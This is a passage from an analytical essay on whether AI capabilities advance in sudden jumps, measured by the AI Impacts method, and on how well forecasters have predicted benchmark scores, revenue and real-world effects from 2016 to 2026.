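Perhaps one technology in ten has ever made a jump equal to more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. Most of AI's famous surprises were much smaller. AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and OpenAI's o3 in 2024 clearly beat earlier scores, AlphaGo was two or three years early, and GPT-3 was early by months at most. ChatGPT brought a jump in use but hardly changed what the best models could do. People's expectations were often less accurate than the trends.

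### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts studied past technologies to judge whether AI is likely to advance abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the method. The researchers collect the record at each date, such as the tallest building or the fastest Atlantic crossing, and decide whether past progress looks like a straight line or an exponential. They then work out how early each new record came:

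years gained = (new record − old record) / (past progress per year) − years since the old record.

Suppose a measure rises by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five, so the device is 95 years early. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms and is the formula the first section applied to prices.

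AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 100 years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable continuation would have reached the new point.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a simple example. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 degrees a year, reaching roughly 30 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at just over 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that 60-degree rise would have taken about 146 years instead of one. Using exact figures, AI Impacts estimates 140 years.

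*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 trends according to its introduction, or 38 according to its summary, and finds ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Besides the superconductor, they are the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, and the intercontinental missile. Neither of the two AI trends had such a jump. The best chess program was at most about four years ahead of trend, in 2008, and the image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead in 2012.

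### A jump in what?

An invention can be a huge jump on one measure and no progress on another. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram. But each extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, when overall price levels were similar. The comparison is rough, since the first figure covers a whole bomb and the second only the explosive, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were cheap for their power at first. A typical cheap AI release is the reverse, with a much lower price but no jump in capability.

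The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend in speed for a 140-character message, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. But the cable was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range became long enough and the record rose fourfold at once. Grace thinks someone following the separate trends for rockets could have predicted the similar jump that missiles caused in 1957. Scores on AI benchmarks can jump in the same way, because models may improve for years before they can finish a task at all.

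Jumps also tend to occur when the rate of progress changes. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

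### Why a third of trends is too high

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32 per cent of the trends it studied. That figure is at best a loose upper limit on the chance of such a jump in a technology picked at random, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes how they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises.

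*a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. Its author judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big. The author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8 per cent).

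A commenter from AI Impacts offered a partial check. The group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies, including seven the author had rated as plausible big jumps, and had found jumps in three. If three in seven is typical, about 5 of the 12 big jumps would be confirmed, or 10 per cent of all the technologies. Both figures rest on one person's reading of mostly Wikipedia articles, so they are only rough estimates.

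The post also estimated when such jumps happen. Excluding printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after a technology began, or after 1750 for older technologies. From this the author estimated the yearly chance of a jump at about 1 per cent for a technology that jumps at some point, and about 0.1 per cent for one picked at random. For AI the author raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30 per cent, but admitted having no principled basis for the adjustment.

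These studies look for jumps of at least ten years, so they are a poor guide to events like R1, whose price was six months to two years ahead of trend. A one-year jump can matter to forecasters in this field, but it is far too small for AI Impacts to record.

### The fall in DNA-sequencing costs

DNA sequencing had a sudden drop in cost that is easier to compare with a cheap AI model. America's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked spending at its sequencing centres since 2001. In January 2008 the centres moved from the older Sanger method to machines that read many fragments of DNA at once, and costs began to fall much faster.

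According to *Historical Perspective, Development and Applications of Next-Generation Sequencing in Plant Virology*, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to $10 million in 2007, or by a factor of 1.5 a year. In *The real cost of sequencing*, Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) put the cost at $340,000 in 2008. At the old rate, that 29-fold drop would have taken almost nine years instead of one, so the new machines put sequencing about eight years ahead of trend.

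The rapid fall continued for several years, and by 2013 sequencing a genome cost about $8,000, roughly 13 years ahead of the old trend. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the institute's data, gives about $500 for 2022, which implies that the cost fell by a factor of only 1.4 a year after 2013. Sequencing had therefore returned to roughly its old rate of progress but kept most of its lead. Extrapolating from the years just after 2008 would have given far too low a price.

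Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, found that the total amount of DNA sequence data had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade, a factor of 3.3 a year. Between 2007 and 2015 the cost per genome fell by a factor of about 2.6 a year, so the use of sequencing seems to have grown at least as fast as its cost fell. The comparison can't show how much of this growth the lower cost caused, because the new machines also made new kinds of research possible.

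Growth later slowed. *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration* reports that by October 2015 the raw data in public archives took 20.6 months to double. According to a later paper with the same title, the archives grew about tenfold in the four years to 2020, doubling about every 14 months. So use kept rising quickly well after the steepest fall in cost had ended.

Other costs became more important as sequencing became cheaper. Muir and colleagues expected storing and analysing the data to take up a growing share of each project's budget, and the institute's figures leave out most of that work. A company that buys cheap tokens but still has to check every answer is in a similar position.

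### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, both from Google's laboratory DeepMind, are still useful cases because researchers had measured progress in each field before these systems appeared. However, neither system is recent, and neither was a general-purpose model.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a top professional about two and a half years ahead of the trend. Earlier programs needed a handicap of free stones to beat professionals. In exhibition matches, that handicap fell from nine stones in August 2008 to four in 2012, and was still four in March 2014. At that average rate of about 0.9 stones a year, programs would have drawn level with professionals in late 2018. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one with no handicap. The trend is rough because it is based on a few matches against different opponents.

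Experts had expected it to take longer. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program that won the 2014 match, told Wired that year that beating a top professional without a handicap might take ten years. AlphaGo did it eight years earlier than he guessed. Lee expected to win easily.

AlphaGo arrived a few years ahead of the trend and even further ahead of expectations. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* attributes the jump to a sudden increase in resources. DeepMind did use a lot of hardware, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in its 2016 *Nature* paper a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

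AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Every two years, researchers in a contest called CASP predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and each prediction is scored from 0 to 100. For the hardest proteins, the winner's median score was around 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016, according to DeepMind's chart of past contests. The first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. The contest's organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory measurement.

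How early AlphaFold 2 arrived depends on which years count as the trend. Averaged over 2006 to 2018, scores rose by roughly 2 points a year, which makes AlphaFold 2 more than ten years early. If the trend starts in 2016, when scores began to rise by almost 10 points a year, it was only about one year early. Starting in 2016 moves most of the surprise to 2018, when the first AlphaFold broke a decade of near-stagnation. Janet Thornton, a biologist who had worked on proteins for decades, said she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime. AlphaFold is the clearest jump in a measured trend among the older AI cases.

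### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, was early evidence that very large language models could do many tasks without special training for each one, though far smaller models now outperform it. At the time, researchers' standard test of such models was how well they predicted the next piece of text. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published a scaling law, a formula for how this prediction error falls as models, data and computing power grow. GPT-3's error was close to what the formula predicted.

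GPT-3 reached its size somewhat ahead of the trend. *a prior for technological discontinuities* and its comments list the largest models, from 340 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020 and GPT-3's 175 billion about four months later. If the first figure dates from October 2018, when Google published BERT, size had grown 50-fold in 16 months. At that rate, the tenfold step to GPT-3 would have taken nine to ten months, so GPT-3 arrived about half a year early.

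People were surprised by how much the predicted improvement let the model do. One commenter on the post wrote that GPT-3 had come sooner than expected and had crossed a personal threshold for "scarily good". Another replied that a model may be on trend in predicting text and still be a jump in reasoning or writing code. Nobody could settle the disagreement, because nobody had a long series of scores for those abilities. GPT-3 was on trend in predicting text, the measure that had such a series, and the error was mainly in people's expectations.

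The same discussion gives a limit on how far ahead of the trend spending could put a project. A secret American project with a $1 trillion budget would have spent about 10,000 times as much as the $100 million projects of the time. But computing power for the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year, so even this project would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, increased the use of language models much more than their capabilities. OpenAI said the underlying model had finished training early that year, and the company was already selling closely related models to software developers. ChatGPT added training for conversation and a free public website. It had a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, the fastest growth its analysts had seen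 in a consumer application.

OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, later told MIT Technology Review that he had not expected it to become so popular with the general public. Forecasters who followed only benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect this either.

The price of tokens doesn't explain the timing of the jump in users either, because OpenAI cut its API price for this class of model by 90 per cent in March 2023, after the jump. Individuals could use the chatbot for free, but the website also meant they no longer had to write software or phrase a request as a text to be continued. ChatGPT therefore shows that use can jump while frontier capabilities barely improve and developers pay the same price as before.

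For some purposes, the jump in use matters more than the jump in capability. The first comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* argues that almost any development looks continuous to someone who studies enough old records afterwards. It would be better to ask whether the effects came too fast for other groups to respond. By that test, ChatGPT was abrupt for schools and rival companies, although a specialist could have seen it coming from OpenAI's earlier models.

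### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with surprising results on two benchmarks. One was ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but the best general language models took four years to go from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The reasoning model o1-preview reached 18 per cent that September, and o1 reached about 32 per cent in December. A preview version of o3 then scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute.

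If the trend starts at o1-preview, o3 arrived less than a year early. A straight line through GPT-3 and GPT-4o would put o3 more than fifty years ahead, but two points near zero are too little data to extrapolate over decades. Search programs built around ordinary language models had also reached about 54 per cent by the time o3 appeared, so the gap between o3 and the best earlier system was smaller than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. The measured trend did jump, but reasoning models as a group caused the jump, which began three months before o3.

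The foundation wrote that people would need to update their intuitions about AI because of o3. That was reasonable, but the version OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was different from the preview and scored about 53 per cent at its medium setting. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it makes the preview harder to compare with models that weren't trained on those puzzles.

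The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was only six weeks old when o3's score of about 25 per cent was announced. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that they would resist AI for at least several years. Expectations were clearly wrong, but the benchmark was too new to have a trend that o3 could jump ahead of. In Epoch AI's own test, the released o3 scored only about 10 per cent, on a slightly different set of problems and probably with less computing. That is still a large improvement on 2 per cent, but much less surprising than the announced score.

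### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The table gives the best scores on the hidden test set. For GPT-6 Astra, it gives the result from the foundation's standard testing software, because the model's other result used tools designed by OpenAI and is not comparable.

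| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Odds (score divided by the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

Measured by the odds in the last column, progress was steady and Astra was not a jump. The odds grew roughly threefold a month before late July and 2.7-fold a month afterwards. In percentage points, progress seems to have tripled in speed, from about 7 a month to 24. But the score can't go below 0 or above 100, so a model near either end has little room to move, which odds allow for and percentage points don't.

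Three scores can't establish a trend, and the first is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the result. The foundation's original paper gave 0.37 per cent as the best score, which would raise the first period's growth slightly. There was also no earlier record from which to calculate years gained. The nearest precedent is ARC-AGI-1, on which the best general models took four years to reach 5 per cent and then seven months to pass 75 per cent. Anyone who expected another four slow years was wrong, but those seven months should have made the faster progress much less surprising.

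### When a pass mark creates the jump

Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, which can make steady progress look sudden. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a ten-step task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier 20-step example. The table shows a model whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task |
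|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 77.6% |

The rate of improvement per step never changes. Yet the first model would probably complete none of 100 tasks, and the model three years later would complete most of them.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in the debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic in GPT-3 is a typical example. The 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent. If such abilities are common, a developer can't know in advance what its next model will be able to do.

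Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, it improved smoothly with size. With enough test questions, small models did better than chance on tasks where they had seemed to fail completely. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

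Wei answered that people often care about exact correctness, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. He is right about practical use, because a company can't delegate a task to a model that succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, but it might delegate it to one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and checks its own work. A smooth trend in accuracy can therefore cause a real jump in deployment. For forecasting, though, Schaeffer and colleagues are right, because the smooth measure shows progress that a pass-or-fail score hides, and so gives forecasters some warning.

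Later research supports parts of both positions. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing, but said some abilities remained hard to predict. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The threshold remained when the researchers gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every case.

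*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer as well as the right one, and the wrong answers' probabilities don't change in a simple way as models grow.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict jumps before they happened. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. They then used the size of that shift to estimate when the ability would appear without the extra training. In their best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing as any they had tested. Computing for the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year,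 so this would give about ten months' notice.

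## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve on benchmarks more slowly than it did. Their worst misses came in 2022, and some later forecasts were close. Forecasts of real-world effects have erred in both directions. Companies promised self-driving cars and workplace agents too soon, but even enthusiasts greatly underestimated how much revenue AI developers would earn. None of the main forecasting exercises has published a forecast of what a given capability would cost, so there is no direct record of how well anyone predicts cheap releases.

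### How to score a forecast

The simplest forecasts answer a yes-or-no question with a probability *p*. The Brier score of such a forecast is

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10 per cent chance. If one happens, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09. If three happen, it is 0.25, the same as answering 50 per cent every time. A forecaster who had said 30 per cent would have scored 0.21. The first forecaster should expect one surprise in ten, so a single unlikely event is little evidence about anyone's skill.

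For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. A result lands at the 90th percentile if the forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance to lower values. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results should fall evenly across the percentiles, with half above the 50th and a tenth above the 90th. The forecaster is underestimating if too many results land near the top, and is giving ranges that are too narrow if too many land at both ends.

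Several of the exercises below used "superforecasters", people who have repeatedly done better than their peers in forecasting tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) says they make up about 1.5 per cent of a self-selected group, and warns that tournament questions are much tidier than most real decisions.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022, and the best model reached 50.3. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they expected 57 per cent and the result was 68. Planned Obsolescence's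 *Language models surprised us* reports that both results were far out in the upper tails of the forecasts. On the two vision benchmarks, models improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at coping with deliberately altered images.

The MATH miss looked worse because Google published the top score, from a model called Minerva, just before the deadline. If the paper had come out two days later, the best published score would still have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Timing doesn't explain the MMLU miss, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached nearly 68 per cent in March.

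Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90 per cent range without this limit. He thought the limit hardly mattered for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, to predict the MATH score in 2026 using software that had no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's 2026 forecast.

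Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. When they predicted 52 per cent on MATH by 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50. In July 2022, after the earlier forecasts had proved too low, he published his own for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 per cent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4 per cent, was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of information.

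Two results near the middle are too few to show that Steinhardt was well calibrated. In his published reasoning, he named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score but forgot that developers would train larger models on more data.

### The tournament of 2022 and the olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. Participants could try to persuade each other before giving their final forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

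| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have done better partly because they followed the news. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55 per cent, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved.

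Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but it would have failed badly on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions was not related to forecasters' views of long-term risk, so we can't use the results to judge whether optimists or pessimists about AI are right.

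Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already had a well-known disagreement about the olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts his probability that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's at more than 16 per cent. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. If we treat 8 and 16 per cent as their forecasts, Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 0.71. The tournament's experts scored 0.84 and its superforecasters 0.95.

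None of these scores is good, since everyone thought the event unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability Christiano had. Under Christiano's proposed rule, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the rule would have favoured Christiano by only about 10 per cent (0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1). A commenter thought a factor of two was far too much for one event that neither man had studied carefully, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

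The medal may also have been a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The same models could have won a different medal if the problems had been easier or harder. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 olympiad, which removed this doubt.

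### One-year forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the organisation AI Digest at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would progress over the next year. They were mostly early in their careers and followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what actually happened.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
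|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
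| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two were almost exact, and one was too high. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Respondents' largest proportional error was on public concern about technology, which they expected to be more than three times as high as it was. Epoch AI found their underestimate of revenue more striking. The survey had given an outdated starting figure for revenue (the true one was about $6.4 billion), but many respondents also underestimated growth. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while they expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

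Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons. All three ratings went up, which gives these medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time.

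### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

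The experts' forecast was too low, but the apparent five-year error is exaggerated because the test had only 15 problems. Their forecast of 14 per cent meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three between them.

A second question used the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's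 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Median forecasts hide a lot of disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A development that surprises the median expert may therefore not surprise a large minority of the panel.

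The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it fully. Todd, who took part in the expert panel, had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

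AI systems may soon do some of this forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a wide range of events, and that AI systems had matched superforecasters on another set of questions. But superforecasters were the less accurate group on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, so matching them does not guarantee good forecasts of AI progress.

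### AI 2027 and its pace

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. It is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers for each stage. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought events were more likely to run behind the scenario than ahead of it.

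In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about a year and a half. The 65 per cent figure combines quite different errors. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, while AI's speedup of programmers' work was well behind.

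Part of the second error came from the scenario's starting point, which assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers considerably in early 2025. A METR experiment published that summer found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project said its early-2025 estimate had been too high because it did not know about this result. Programmers' actual gains in 2025 may therefore have been closer to the predicted gains than the grade suggests.

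By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace of AI progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these estimates put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

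Other specialists had also expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The new estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and the measure relies on scores in well-defined tests. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that progress has been slower than forecast. On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from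 June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. *AI 2027* can therefore look too slow or too fast, depending on whether one judges it by tests or by daily work.

### Cars, agents and other things that came late

The best-known overoptimistic forecasts about AI concern self-driving cars. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and Ford planned to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Tesla's robotaxis did not start carrying paying passengers until June 2025, and then only in a small part of Austin with an employee in each car.

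The technology did work in some places. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The forecasts were wrong about how soon companies could extend it to other cities, different weather and rare situations on the road. They also came from people raising money or selling cars, and none gave a probability, so we can't score them as we can a tournament forecast.

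Researchers without a commercial stake have also misjudged the pace of AI progress. The machine-learning experts AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in robotics and games but underestimated it in language. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, and it did so in 2021, according to Planned Obsolescence. Respondents to a second survey in mid-2022 expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

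Predictions about AI at work have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so its 20 per cent success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and companies did start using coding agents in 2025. Todd's rule of thumb is more favourable to AI executives. He found that developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

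Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are more informative, because she chose the tasks in advance and gave each a probability. In January she gave AI an 80 per cent chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, and a 20 per cent chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. In each of four other fields, she likewise gave an easier task 80 per cent and a harder one 20 per cent. When she checked in August, AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics and somewhat ahead in video games. She found no clear example of AI organising a birthday party, and it was still far from being able to organise the wedding (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected, but she noted that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

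### Do the errors follow a pattern?

These cases suggest that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects on the world. A tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 is the fairest test of this, because the same crowd answered both kinds of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

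The forecasts showed no overall bias, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market values, though the error was small enough to be chance. Prieto doubted that all of these measures reflected the effects of AI. Some questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The crowd did only a little better than someone who spread probability evenly over the possible range. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT changed the field or soon afterwards.

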